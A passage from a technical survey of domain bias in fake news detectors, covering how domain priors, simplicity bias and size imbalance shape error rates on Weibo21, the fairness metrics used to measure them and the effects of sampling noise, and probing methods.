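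MDFEND's gate receives the sentence vector, but M3FEND's adapter receives only domain information, so two items with the same official domain and the same similarities get the same weights, however different their wording. The blend reduces the influence of the official domain label. But Zhu and colleagues train the comparison to detect fake news, not to name the subject correctly, because they wanted to avoid depending on an unreliable domain classifier. As a side effect, training can shift the similarities towards whatever combination of domains best predicts the truth label.

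Zhu and colleagues also tested M3FEND with parts removed. Without the memory of past news, its F1 score on Weibo21 fell from 0.922 to 0.918. Replacing the adapter's weights with a plain average, which stops domain information from affecting the verdict, lowered it to 0.916. Removing the semantic features lowered it to 0.825. Supplying the domain therefore raised F1 by 0.006. Either the domain adds little to what is in the text, or the network had already inferred the domain from the wording. Overall scores can't separate these explanations or show whether the gain came from the priors or from better use of the text.

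A detector can still use the domain as evidence when a story has no human-assigned domain label. FuDFEND, by Liang and colleagues, feeds the output of a domain classifier into a gate like MDFEND's. The classifier might score a story about a new iPhone lifting Apple's share price as 70% technology, 20% business and 10% finance. The detector can then process datasets that have no domain labels, and it still applies whatever it learned about each domain from Weibo21.

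### Small domains in an averaged loss

Size imbalance works differently. The training loss is an average over items, so each domain's own average loss counts in proportion to its size:

total loss = Σ (items in domain ÷ all items) × average loss in domain

Society has a weight of 0.292 in the total loss, and science has a weight of 0.026. If an adjustment to the network lowers the average loss in society by 0.01 and raises it in science by 0.10, the total still falls by about 0.0003. Training therefore favours the adjustment, even though the average loss rises ten times as much in science as it falls in society.

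Such trade-offs arise only where domains compete for the same weights. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best score for a science item would not depend on the number of society items. In practice, training data is limited. Zhu and colleagues train on 60% of Weibo21, which leaves about 140 science items and 110 real disaster items. Their batches of 64 contain, on average, 19 society items, fewer than two science items, and one or two real disaster items.

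Pooling domains does not always harm the small ones. In experiments by Nan and colleagues, a BERT detector scored 0.78 on military news when trained on that domain alone and 0.91 when trained on all nine. On science news, the smallest domain, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.78. Some small domains seem to gain more from shared patterns than they lose by competing with larger domains.

The prior should also make false alarms more common where most items are fake, and missed fakes more common where most items are real. Size imbalance doesn't predict this pattern, because a poorly fitted domain could have too many false alarms, too many missed fakes or both.

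### Why networks favour easy features

The log-odds formula describes the best possible detector. A real network may rely on the domain more than the formula justifies because of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple decision rules first.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured this bias using datasets in which every item had several features, each enough to determine the label. The simplest feature needed only one cut, at zero, to separate the two classes. The harder features needed four cuts because the classes alternated in five bands. The researchers trained networks on all the features together, then shuffled some features among the test items to see whether the predictions depended on them.

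The networks relied only on the simplest feature, since their performance dropped to chance when the researchers shuffled it but didn't change when they shuffled all the harder ones. Similarly, when pictures showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or truck, the networks used only the digit. In another version, the researchers added noise so that the simple feature could classify only 95% of items correctly, while each of the others could still classify all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and lost accuracy.

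The simple features in these experiments were almost perfect predictors, whereas guessing from the domain gets only 62% of Weibo21 right. Detectors get around 90%, so they must be using a great deal besides the domain. They may still favour the domain, because recognising disaster vocabulary is surely easier than recognising an implausible claim about a disaster. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves that small networks depend mainly on a simple direction in the data, but only where that direction separates the classes completely. The domain doesn't separate them completely in Weibo21, where every domain contains both fake and real news.

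*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) covers a case closer to fake news, in which simple features predicted the label only in certain subgroups. The networks still used the complex features. The paper compares this to a multi-level decision tree, where a simple cue decides some cases and finer distinctions decide the rest. A classifier trained on Weibo21 could plausibly learn something similar, since the domain helps predict the label for disaster and finance items but is nearly useless for health and education.

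According to *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023), simple features in a network's early layers prevent later layers from learning complex ones. The paper also cautions that the simple feature is sometimes the best and least biased predictor available, so a feature that is easy to learn is not necessarily a shortcut.

Using a larger model does not stop a classifier from relying on superficial differences in style. Verma found that a classifier can learn such differences quickly: a linear one needed only 543 of ISOT's articles to reach an F1 of 0.93. Verma then trained classifiers on some ISOT topics and tested them on others. The linear classifier's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fake items above real ones, fell by 5 points. DistilBERT, a pretrained network with 66 million parameters, did better than the linear classifier on familiar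 topics, but its average precision fell by 13 points. Publishers' conventions changed along with the topics in this test, so the drops can't be attributed to subject matter alone.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) suggests that more data may help, because learners should move from simple shortcuts to complex features as data accumulates. The paper treats learning as compression, where the aim is to minimize the length of the rule plus the length of the information needed to correct its mistakes. A complex rule is longer, but its length counts only once, while the corrections it saves add up with every item. In a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks changed features in the order the theory predicts.

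Knowing the domain saves about 0.07 bits per item in Weibo21, or about 620 bits over the whole dataset, while recording the nine domains' fake shares to a sensible precision takes perhaps 50. A detector that receives the domain label needs to learn little more than these shares, but a text-only detector must also learn to recognise the subjects. A larger collection with the same fake shares would not make the prior obsolete, because the prior is useful as long as the text leaves doubt about some items. More data helps only if it lets the detector learn better text evidence or if the new items have different fake shares.

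### A worked example

A calculation with invented text evidence shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose that in every domain the text evidence (the log-likelihood ratio) follows a normal distribution with a mean of +3.125 for fake items and −3.125 for real ones, and a standard deviation of 2.5 for both. (The absolute value of the mean must be half the square of the standard deviation for these to be valid log-likelihood ratios.) The text is therefore equally informative in every domain, and small samples cannot distort the result.

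The most accurate classifier adds the prior to the text evidence and flags the item if the sum is above 0. For disaster news, it flags every item with text evidence above −1.16. This cut-off is (−1.16 + 3.125) ÷ 2.5 = 0.79 standard deviations above the mean for real items, and 21.6% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The same calculation gives the other entries in the table.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | All errors |
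|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster, with prior | 21.6% | 4.3% | 8.4% |
| Finance, with prior | 5.1% | 19.5% | 9.0% |
| Either domain, without prior | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Using the prior reduces total errors in both domains, so the classifier that uses it is more accurate on any test set with the same fake shares. But it flags real disaster items more than four times as often as real finance items. The classifier without priors has equal error rates in both domains and meets Li and colleagues' strict definition of an unbiased detector. The most accurate classifier in this example can't meet that definition as long as the fake shares differ and the text is imperfect evidence of whether an item is fake.

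If the same calculation covers all nine Weibo21 domains, the priors reduce the overall error only slightly, from 10.6% to 9.9%. But they also open a gap of more than 16 points between the false positive rates in disaster and finance.

These rates resemble those Li and colleagues measured for M3FEND, but that isn't evidence that M3FEND adds priors in this way, because the standard deviation of 2.5 is an arbitrary choice. With a standard deviation of 4, the text is far more informative, and the gap narrows to false positive rates of 4.4% in disaster and 1.2% in finance. With a standard deviation of 1, the text is so uninformative that the best classifier flags 75% of real disaster items as fake.

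If the fake share of disaster news falls from 76.2% to 27.4%, the level of finance, while the wording of fake and real items stays the same, a classifier that still uses the old prior keeps its false positive and false negative rates. But its total error doubles from 8.4% to 16.9% because most items are now real. Out of 1,000 disaster items, it flags 157 of the 726 real ones as fake. The classifier without priors flags 77, and its total error stays at 10.6%.

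A smaller change can also make the old prior harmful, because it helps only while more than about 64% of disaster items are fake. When 50% are fake, using the old prior gives an error of 13.0%. Updating the prior works best and lowers the error to 9.0%, but it requires knowing the new fake share.

In one of Verma's experiments on ISOT, a linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.99 on an ordinary random split to 0.81 on new topics. The share of fake items in the test set also fell, from 46.1% to 11.9%. When Verma removed real items at random to bring the fake share back to 46.1%, F1 rose to 0.94. The lower share of fakes therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the fall, partly because F1 itself drops when fake items are rarer.

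In live use, the ratio of real to fake items can differ even more from the ratio in training collections. The online test of M3FEND by Zhu and colleagues had about 300 real items for every fake one, which makes the prior −5.7. If the classifier in the example were given 3,000 real items and 10 fake ones, it would flag about 320 of the real items as fake without a prior, and about 650 with the prior for disaster news.

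## Measuring domain bias through error rates

Researchers need to compare a detector's error rates across all domains to see how far it falls short of the equal rates that Li and colleagues ask for. Weibo21 has nine domains, so each detector has eighteen error rates, two for each domain. Papers usually condense these into two or three numbers.

### FPED, FNED and Total

The usual approach compares each domain's error rates with the overall rates, which come from pooling the items of all domains:

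FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR(d)|

FNED = Σ |FNR − FNR(d)|

Total = FPED + FNED

FPED stands for "false positive equality difference" and FNED for "false negative equality difference". FPR(d) and FNR(d) are the false positive and false negative rates in domain d, FPR and FNR are the overall rates, and each sum runs over all domains. A value of 0 means every domain has the same rate.

The earlier example of 100 disaster items and 100 finance items gives these figures:

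| | Real items flagged | FPR | Fake items passed | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 5 of 25 | 20.0% | 3 of 75 | 4.0% |
| Finance | 4 of 75 | 5.3% | 4 of 25 | 16.0% |
| Overall | 9 of 100 | 9.0% | 7 of 100 | 7.0% |

FPED is 0.110 + 0.037 = 0.147, FNED is 0.030 + 0.090 = 0.120, and Total is 0.267.

A detector can have a low Total and still perform poorly. One that labels every item fake has the same error rates in every domain, so its Total is 0, the best possible score.

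These measures come from research on abusive comments. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The network gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", because the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments. To measure this bias, they wrote sentence templates and inserted about 50 identity terms into them, producing 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They added up the gaps between each term's error rates and the overall rates.

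"Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification" adds up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, and reports a sum of 74.13. Adding harmless training text containing the affected terms reduced the sum to 52.94. No single gap can exceed 1, so one model can't reach 74 on about 50 terms. Each model was trained ten times, and the published figures presumably add up all ten runs, which would make the average gap about 0.15 before the text was added.

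Because the templates are shared, a large difference in error rates between two terms suggests that the terms themselves cause it. Fake news studies apply the same formulas to naturally occurring news, where disaster and finance items differ in both their text and their proportion of fakes. FPED and FNED still measure how uneven the errors are in these studies, but they can't be used to identify the cause.

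### Error rates on Weibo21

Li and colleagues published the error rates of four detectors in four domains with imbalanced labels. MDFEND and M3FEND are the domain-aware detectors described earlier. EANN is designed to remove features specific to one event, and EDDFN combines domain-specific features with shared ones. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

| Detector | Disaster | Politics | Finance | Entertainment |
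|---|---|---|---|---|
| EANN | 17.6% / 7.4% | 21.2% / 4.2% | 9.4% / 16.4% | 7.4% / 13.1% |
| EDDFN | 26.7% / 6.6% | 19.2% / 12.6% | 7.3% / 19.2% | 7.4% / 14.3% |
| MDFEND | 14.7% / 5.7% | 17.1% / 5.9% | 5.7% / 13.7% | 4.4% / 14.3% |
| M3FEND | 20.6% / 4.1% | 23.1% / 4.2% | 5.7% / 13.7% | 2.5% / 14.3% |

All four detectors more often mistake real items for fake in disaster and politics, where most items are fake, and more often miss fakes in finance and entertainment, where most items are real. But the rates suggest that the detectors shared the same test items. If so, a few misleading items could have skewed all four results in the same direction.

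M3FEND's error rates in disaster and finance are close to those of the most accurate classifier in the earlier worked example with normally distributed text evidence. The largest difference is in the share of fake finance news missed, which is 13.7% for M3FEND and 19.5% in the example. That gap amounts to only about four news items.

Over all nine Chinese domains and the three English ones, the Totals look like this:

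| Detector | Uses domain labels | F1, Chinese | Total, Chinese | F1, English | Total, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | No | 0.875 | 0.990 | 0.805 | 0.344 |
| TextCNN | No | 0.893 | 1.027 | 0.811 | 0.279 |
| RoBERTa | No | 0.888 | 1.240 | 0.826 | 0.523 |
| StyleLSTM | No | 0.905 | 1.108 | 0.827 | 0.280 |
| DualEmo | No | 0.903 | 0.969 | 0.819 | 0.376 |
| MDFEND | Yes | 0.912 | 1.105 | 0.843 | 0.545 |
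| M3FEND | Yes | 0.921 | 1.097 | 0.845 | 0.587 |

BiGRU is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. StyleLSTM and DualEmo are similar networks with extra features for writing style and emotion, respectively.

On the Chinese data, the domain-aware detectors have about the same Totals as the others. On the English data, M3FEND's Total is more than twice TextCNN's, so supplying the domain might make a detector treat domains less equally.

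But M3FEND also has a higher F1 than TextCNN in every English domain. The improvement is largest in PolitiFact (from 0.715 to 0.848) and smaller in COVID (0.885 to 0.939) and GossipCop (0.795 to 0.824). GossipCop supplies three-quarters of the fake items, so it largely determines the overall false negative rate. M3FEND probably moved the false negative rates of the two smaller domains further below the overall rate, which would explain why most of the increase is in FNED (from 0.162 to 0.440). A reader who saw only the Totals would conclude that M3FEND was worse than TextCNN for at least one domain, but the F1 scores don't show any such domain.

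### Worst-domain accuracy and PFS

Total ignores how accurate a detector is, so Feng and colleagues report two further measures. Worst-domain accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any one domain. The Performance Fairness Synergistic Score (PFS) combines overall accuracy with Total:

PFS = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × e^(−2 × Total)

Their study covers detectors that use both text and images. On Weibo21, it provides the clearest example of two detectors that accuracy can't tell apart:

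| Detector | Accuracy | Worst-domain accuracy | Total | PFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGMD | 91.63% | 89.66% | 0.542 | 0.801 |
| DAMMFND | 91.58% | 86.96% | 0.930 | 0.764 |
| MMDFND | 88.65% | 75.00% | 1.586 | 0.718 |
| MRML | 71.72% | 63.64% | 0.563 | 0.639 |

The team designed its own detector, EGMD, to reduce domain bias. EGMD and DAMMFND differ by only 0.05 points in accuracy, but DAMMFND's Total is 72% higher. Total has to be read alongside accuracy, though. MRML's Total is nearly as low as EGMD's, but MRML misclassifies more than a quarter of the items.

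PFS does rank MRML last. But the relative weight it gives to accuracy and evenness is arbitrary and varies. Cutting Total from 1.0 to 0.9 raises PFS as much as gaining 0.75 points of accuracy, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 has the same effect as gaining about 2 points. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the constants reflect a preference for accuracy, and they base their conclusions mainly on the separate measures.

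Worst-domain accuracy is easier to interpret because it is the accuracy that readers of one domain get, but it combines the two kinds of error. In the two-domain example above, worst-domain accuracy equals overall accuracy despite a fourfold difference in false alarms between the domains.

### Can an accurate detector have equal error rates?

Calibration is also desirable, but it is hard to combine with equal error rates when domains have different shares of fake items. A detector is calibrated within each domain if its scores match the actual proportions of fake items there. For example, 70% of the disaster items that it scores at 0.7 are fake, as are 70% of the finance items with that score.

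The conflict became well known through COMPAS, an American tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were calibrated for both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that both sides could be right. In terms of news, they consider three conditions:

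1. The scores are calibrated within each domain.
2. Real items have the same average score in both domains.
3. Fake items have the same average score in both domains.

Their theorem states that all three conditions can hold only if the two domains have the same fake share or the available information allows perfect prediction. A second theorem extends this result to approximate versions of the conditions.

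A few lines of algebra show why. Let b be a domain's fake share, x the average score of its fake items and y the average score of its real ones. Calibration makes the average score of the whole domain equal to b, so

b = bx + (1 − b)y, and therefore y / (1 − x) = b / (1 − b)

The right-hand side is 3.19 for disaster news in Weibo21 and 0.38 for finance news. The same x and y can't give both values unless x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

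This result is about average scores, whereas FPED and FNED use verdicts at a threshold. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, deals with verdicts. Let p be the fake share and PPV the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged items that really are fake. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a detector has the same imperfect precision in two domains with different shares of fake news, its false positive and false negative rates can't both match across the domains. For example, if precision is 90% and the false negative rate is 10% in both disaster and finance, the false positive rate must be 32% in disaster and 3.8% in finance. If both error rates are instead 10% in both domains, a "fake" verdict is right 97% of the time in disaster but only 77% of the time in finance.

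Neither theorem proves that a calibrated detector must have unequal error rates at a threshold of 0.5. If the only useful clue is a phrase that occurs in 90% of fake items and 10% of real ones in both domains, a calibrated detector scores disaster items at 0.97 with the phrase and 0.26 without it, and finance items at 0.77 and 0.04. The domains' different shares of fake items change the scores but don't move any of them across the threshold. The detector therefore flags exactly the items that contain the phrase, and its false positive and false negative rates are both 10% in each domain.

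Real news varies widely in wording, so some items are close enough to the threshold for the domain to change their predicted label, as in the earlier normal example. If that example's assumptions hold in all nine Weibo21 domains, the most accurate classifier possible has a Total of 0.74, even though no domain is harder than another. A detector's Total can therefore be well above zero without any failure of training.

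Ordinary training also pushes detectors in this direction. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that the closer a model's loss is to the best achievable, the closer the model must be to calibration within each group. If the groups have different base rates and the outcome is uncertain, such a model must also give different average scores to members of different groups with the same true label. In their experiments on income and criminal justice data, models were fairly well calibrated even without the group as an input. A text-only news detector is in a similar position if the wording reveals the domain.

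### Reasons to want equal rates anyway

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that unequal error rates are a poor sign of an unfair algorithm. Groups with different distributions of risk will generally have different error rates even if every individual risk estimate is accurate. To equalise the rates, a decision-maker has to treat some low-risk people as high-risk or the reverse. For news, this would mean passing some disaster items that are probably fake, or flagging some finance items that are probably real.

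Their argument depends on accurate estimates of risk, and they warn that biased labels or unrepresentative data can distort these estimates. Fake news collections have this problem because their fake shares are largely artefacts of how the data were collected, so a score calibrated on Weibo21 may be badly calibrated on later posts. False positive and false negative rates carry over better to new data, because a change in the fake share alone doesn't affect them.

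Unequal error rates also harm particular groups of people. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) distinguishes between the sources of information, its subjects and the people who seek it. A high false positive rate in disaster news harms people who post true reports and people who need them. A high false negative rate in financial news exposes investors to more false stories and damages the reputations of the people and companies in those stories.

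Chouldechova shows how to calculate such harm. If every flag brings the same penalty, the difference in average penalty between two groups of innocent people is that penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If a platform cut the audience of flagged posts by 80%, then with M3FEND's error rates, true disaster reports would lose 16.5% of their audience on average, and true finance reports would lose 4.6%.

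The harm depends on how the platform uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that a biased score can be unfair when a website deletes comments automatically, but have the opposite effect when moderators use it to decide what to review first. Moderators then see comments with inflated scores sooner, so the harmless ones may appear on the site sooner. The same would apply to true disaster reports in a queue for fact-checkers.

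Equal error rates across domains are a sensible aim when flags carry automatic penalties and nobody knows what share of each domain's items is fake in live use. If those shares are known and stable, and people mainly need to know how likely each item is to be fake, calibration matters more, even though it leaves error rates somewhat unequal.

### How much of a Total is chance?

M3FEND's false positive rate of 20.6% in disaster news is based on very few items. The published rates are consistent with a test set of about a fifth of Weibo21, in which M3FEND flagged 7 of 34 real disaster items as fake. The other counts below are also inferred from the published rates, and the intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

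| M3FEND on Weibo21 | Errors | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real disaster items flagged | 7 of 34 | 20.6% | 10–37% |
| Fake disaster items passed | 5 of 122 | 4.1% | 2–9% |
| Real finance items flagged | 11 of 192 | 5.7% | 3–10% |
| Fake finance items passed | 10 of 73 | 13.7% | 8–23% |

M3FEND's error rates probably differ between the two domains. If its false positive rate were the same in both, a difference at least this unusual would occur in about one in a hundred test sets (by Fisher's exact test). For false negative rates, the figure is about one in forty. But the size of the difference is very uncertain. M3FEND could wrongly flag real disaster items at twice the rate of real finance items, or at ten times the rate.

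Li and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.868 for M3FEND on disaster news. The counts in the table give 0.885, so the two results probably come from different training runs. Two more missed fakes would account for the difference.

Chance has a larger effect on Total, because the absolute values stop random gaps from cancelling out. Suppose that a detector's true error rate is p in every domain. If a domain has n real test items, its measured false positive rate will still differ from the overall rate, by an average of roughly

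0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The same formula applies to false negatives, with n as the number of fake items. (It slightly overstates the gap for large domains, which make up a good part of the overall rate. The results below correct for this.) Take p = 10% and a test set with a fifth of each Weibo21 domain. Science then has about 19 fake items, and its expected false negative gap is 0.055. Society has about 294, and its expected gap is 0.011. Adding up all eighteen gaps gives:

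| Sum of expected gaps | Value |
|---|---|
| FPED | 0.26 |
| FNED | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.51 |

A detector with equal error rates across domains would therefore have a measured Total of about 0.5 on average, usually between 0.3 and 0.7 because of sampling. If the test set were a tenth of Weibo21, the average would be about 0.7.

Most text detectors on Weibo21 have Totals of around 1 or more, which is too high for chance alone, so their errors are uneven across domains. But the difference between TextCNN (1.027) and M3FEND (1.097) is too small to be meaningful. The English test set is larger and has only three domains, so chance adds only about 0.1 to a Total there and can't easily explain why M3FEND's is 0.31 higher than TextCNN's.

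EGMD's Total of 0.542 is about what a detector with equal error rates across domains would score on a test set of this size. That is a good result for EGMD, but it also means Weibo21 is too small to show much further improvement. Feng and colleagues average their results over five training runs, which evens out differences between runs. But if they calculated a Total for each run and then averaged the Totals, the contribution from chance would remain.

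Chance adds less to the Total when the true gaps are large, so subtracting 0.5 from every Total would remove too much from some of them. If a domain's true rate is far above the overall rate, sampling error is about as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. In the normal example, the most accurate classifier has a true Total of 0.74, but its measured Total would average about 0.92 on a fifth of Weibo21. That is not far below the published Totals of ordinary text detectors, though the example's assumed strength of text evidence is arbitrary.

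Small test sets also distort worst-domain accuracy, because the lowest of nine noisy figures tends to be low partly by chance. A detector that is truly 90% accurate in every domain would have a measured worst-domain accuracy of about 86% on average. DAMMFND's 86.96% could be mostly due to chance in one domain.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for algorithmic fairness in general. They proved that several common summaries of group differences are too high on average, including the mean absolute gap, which is closely related to FPED. The overestimate is larger when groups are small. The bootstrap, the usual remedy for uncertainty, can also fail, because recalculating the measure on many random resamples of the test items adds more noise to a measure that is already too high.

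Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance of the error rates between groups, because the amount that sampling noise adds to it is easy to calculate. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the mean sampling variance of the individual rates, so a researcher can subtract the mean sampling variance. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces this correction to a 1954 method by the statistician William Cochran, and sets any negative result to zero. For bootstrap intervals, Lum and colleagues add a second correction for the noise that resampling introduces. When they applied their method to a standard income dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer did.

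The basic correction lowers the standard deviation of M3FEND's false positive rates across disaster, politics, finance and entertainment from 10.4 to 9.3 percentage points, and that of its false negative rates from 5.7 to 4.8 points. Most of the variation between these four domains remains, as expected, since they were picked for their lopsided labels. The five other domains might vary much less.

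### The number of domains and the threshold

Total is a sum, so it tends to grow with the number of domains. M3FEND looks fairer on the English data than on the Chinese data by Total (0.587 versus 1.097), but less fair by Total per domain (0.20 versus 0.12). DAMMFND's Total is 0.930 on the nine domains of Weibo21 and 0.645 on the six domains of the English FineFake dataset, or 0.10 and 0.11 per domain.

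The measure also depends on how a researcher divides the data into domains. Splitting a domain with a gap of 0.05 into two halves with identical error rates raises its contribution to 0.10, although the detector hasn't changed. Splitting a domain can never lower its contribution. Dividing by the number of domains removes this simple doubling, but smaller domains still have noisier error rates. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* therefore warns against using uncorrected measures to compare different groupings.

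Error gaps between domains also depend on the threshold. In the normal example, at a threshold of 0.5, the best classifier's false positive rates in disaster and finance differ by 16.5 points and its false negative rates by 15. If a cautious platform flags only items that score above 0.9, the false positive gap shrinks to about 4 points and the false negative gap grows to about 31. The platform can change the threshold at any time, and this affects whether the errors mainly harm truthful disaster reporters or readers of finance news.

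Dixon and colleagues chose the threshold at which the overall false positive and false negative rates were equal. This at least makes the settings of different detectors comparable, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.5 can favour a detector whose scores tend to be high or low.

### Measures that need no threshold

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, developed measures based on the scores themselves. Three of them use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake item scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. For news domains, the three measures are:

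- **Subgroup AUC** compares the domain's fake items with its own real items. A low value means that the detector can't tell them apart within the domain.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares the domain's real items with fake items from all other domains. A low value means that the domain's real items score too high, which leads to false alarms.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares the domain's fake items with real items from elsewhere. A low value means that its fake items score too low, which leads to missed fakes.

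These measures can distinguish two problems that FPED and FNED mix together: separating fake from real articles poorly within a domain, and scoring the whole domain too high or too low. In a test by Borkan and colleagues, an early toxicity classifier had a Subgroup AUC of 0.98 for sentences containing the word "gay", which means it separated toxic ones from harmless ones well. But its BPSN AUC was only 0.57, because harmless sentences with that word scored almost as high as toxic sentences about other groups.

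The normal example produces a milder version of this pattern. With finance as the only other domain, the best classifier has a Subgroup AUC of 0.96 for disaster news, a BPSN AUC of 0.88 and a BNSP AUC of 0.99. Without the priors, all three would be 0.96. A detector that had seen too few real disaster reports would be more likely to have a low Subgroup AUC. The pattern suggests domain bias but doesn't prove it, because real disaster reports might score high due to their wording, even if the detector doesn't recognise the domain.

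Two other measures, the Average Equality Gaps, compare items with the same true label. One is based on how often a real disaster item scores higher than a real item from another domain, and the other on the same comparison between fake items. If the detector treats the domains equally, the rate is 50% and the gap is 0. These measures detect even shifts too small to put any real item above a fake one, so a gap is not necessarily a practical problem.

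All of these measures work when domains have different shares of fake items, since each compares one set of fake or real items with another, regardless of the sets' sizes. Pinned AUC, an earlier threshold-free measure that Dixon and colleagues introduced alongside the error rate differences, compares a sample from one group with a sample of the whole dataset. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) concludes that it doesn't work when groups have different class proportions, which rules it out for Weibo21.

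An AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but one based on only 34 real disaster reports is still uncertain, so it needs an interval as much as an error rate does. The most useful figures a study can publish are the numbers of real and fake test items in each domain and how many of each the detector got wrong. From those counts, anyone can calculate the error rates' intervals, the corrected variance and the Total.

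A researcher who has the individual verdicts can also measure directly how much chance contributes to Total. The researcher shuffles the domain labels among the real test items, does the same among the fake ones, recalculates Total, and repeats this a few thousand times. The shuffled Totals show what the same detector would score on the same items if its errors were unrelated to the domain.

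## Testing whether a detector relies on the domain

To test whether a detector uses the domain as evidence, a researcher has to change the text, the detector's internal state or the training data, and see how its verdicts change. Uneven error rates alone aren't enough, because they can also occur when the detector has too little data on some domains. Tests that only describe the data or the detector take less work and help the researcher decide what to change.

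### A baseline that receives only the domain

The simplest test is to train a classifier on the domain label alone and compare its accuracy with that of guessing the same truth label for every item. On Weibo21, such a classifier can at best guess each domain's more common truth label, which is right 62.4% of the time. If the classifier beats the single guess, the domain helps predict the truth label in that dataset, but this doesn't show that any particular detector uses it.

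The same idea works for narrower cues. Zhu and colleagues train a model on only the people, places and other entities named in each item, so that it learns any link between those names and the labels.

The 30-point gap between a detector's 92% accuracy and the baseline's 62% doesn't measure the detector's skill, because domain and wording cues overlap. A detector that ignores the domain could correctly classify, from their wording, most of the items the baseline gets right.

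The baseline is more useful for splitting the test items into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. A detector that relies on the domain should do worse on the second group. Within a single domain, though, comparing the two groups is the same as comparing the false positive and false negative rates, so a gap has the same possible causes.

### Word statistics and attribution

Word statistics can show how a text-only detector might pick up the domain. A common measure is pointwise mutual information:

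PMI(word, fake) = log [P(word and fake) / (P(word) × P(fake))]

The score is positive if a word occurs in fake items more often than chance would predict. Zhou and colleagues calculated it for FakeNewsNet headlines and got nearly the same list of suspicious words as their word-weighting model produced.

The statistic is more informative when calculated within each domain as well as overall. Suppose that "earthquake" occurs in 240 of Weibo21's 591 fake disaster items, in 75 of the 185 real ones, and nowhere else. Across the dataset, the word is 3.3 times as common in fake items as in real ones. Within disaster news it is equally common in both (41%), so it indicates only the domain. A storm's name that occurs only in fake disaster items, however, would predict the label even within disaster news.

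Attribution methods describe the detector rather than the dataset, by dividing an item's score among its words. In a linear model the division is exact, since each word's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value in the text. Neural networks need approximations. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) examines language models used as text classifiers. It identifies attention heads (components that pass information between words) that focus on shortcut words and push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole input. The paper's method traces these early decisions back to individual words.

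If "earthquake" gets a high attribution, the word contributed to the score under that method's assumptions, but the attribution doesn't show whether the cause was the domain's prior or a phrase such as "earthquake predicted for Friday", which is good evidence of a fake. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore also switch off the attention heads they have identified.

### Probing the internal representation

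A probe is a small classifier that predicts the domain from the detector's internal vector for each item. The researcher freezes the detector, trains the probe on some of the vectors and tests it on others. On Weibo21, the probe's accuracy has to exceed the 29% achieved by always answering "society".

Probes are usually linear, because a more powerful probe might learn to infer the domain from faint cues. *OOD-Probe* (2022) gives a related reason: the accuracy of linear probes differs more between informative and uninformative representations than the accuracy of more powerful probes does. Running the same probe on the encoder's vectors from before it was trained on fake news provides a useful baseline. If the probe's accuracy is higher after training, the detector has made the domain easier to read from its vectors.

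Even then, the truth label can affect the probe's result, because a vector that encodes only whether an item is fake still carries some information about its domain. In Weibo21, guessing "disaster" for every fake item and "finance" for every real one separates those two domains with 74% accuracy, compared with 63% for always guessing "finance". Running the probe separately on real and fake items removes this effect.

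Some studies plot the vectors instead. *Embracing Domain Differences in Fake News* (2021) describes a detector with one vector for domain-specific information and another for information shared across domains. In the plots, only the domain-specific vectors cluster by domain. Feng and colleagues show a similar loss of domain clusters for EGMD, but treat it only as qualitative support because the plot depends on how the software reduces many dimensions to two. A probe may still detect the domain when the plot shows no clusters.

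A successful probe shows that a detector encodes the domain, but the detector's final layer may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and measuring how the model's output changes. The paper found that high probe accuracy does not mean that the model uses the information for its main task.

The original deletion method fits a linear probe, removes the vector directions that the probe used, and repeats this with new probes. For a fake news detector, the researcher would then run the final layer on the altered vectors. If the detector had been adding each domain's prior, scores should fall for disaster news and rise for finance news. A general loss of accuracy would be much weaker evidence, because deleting almost anything can damage a network.

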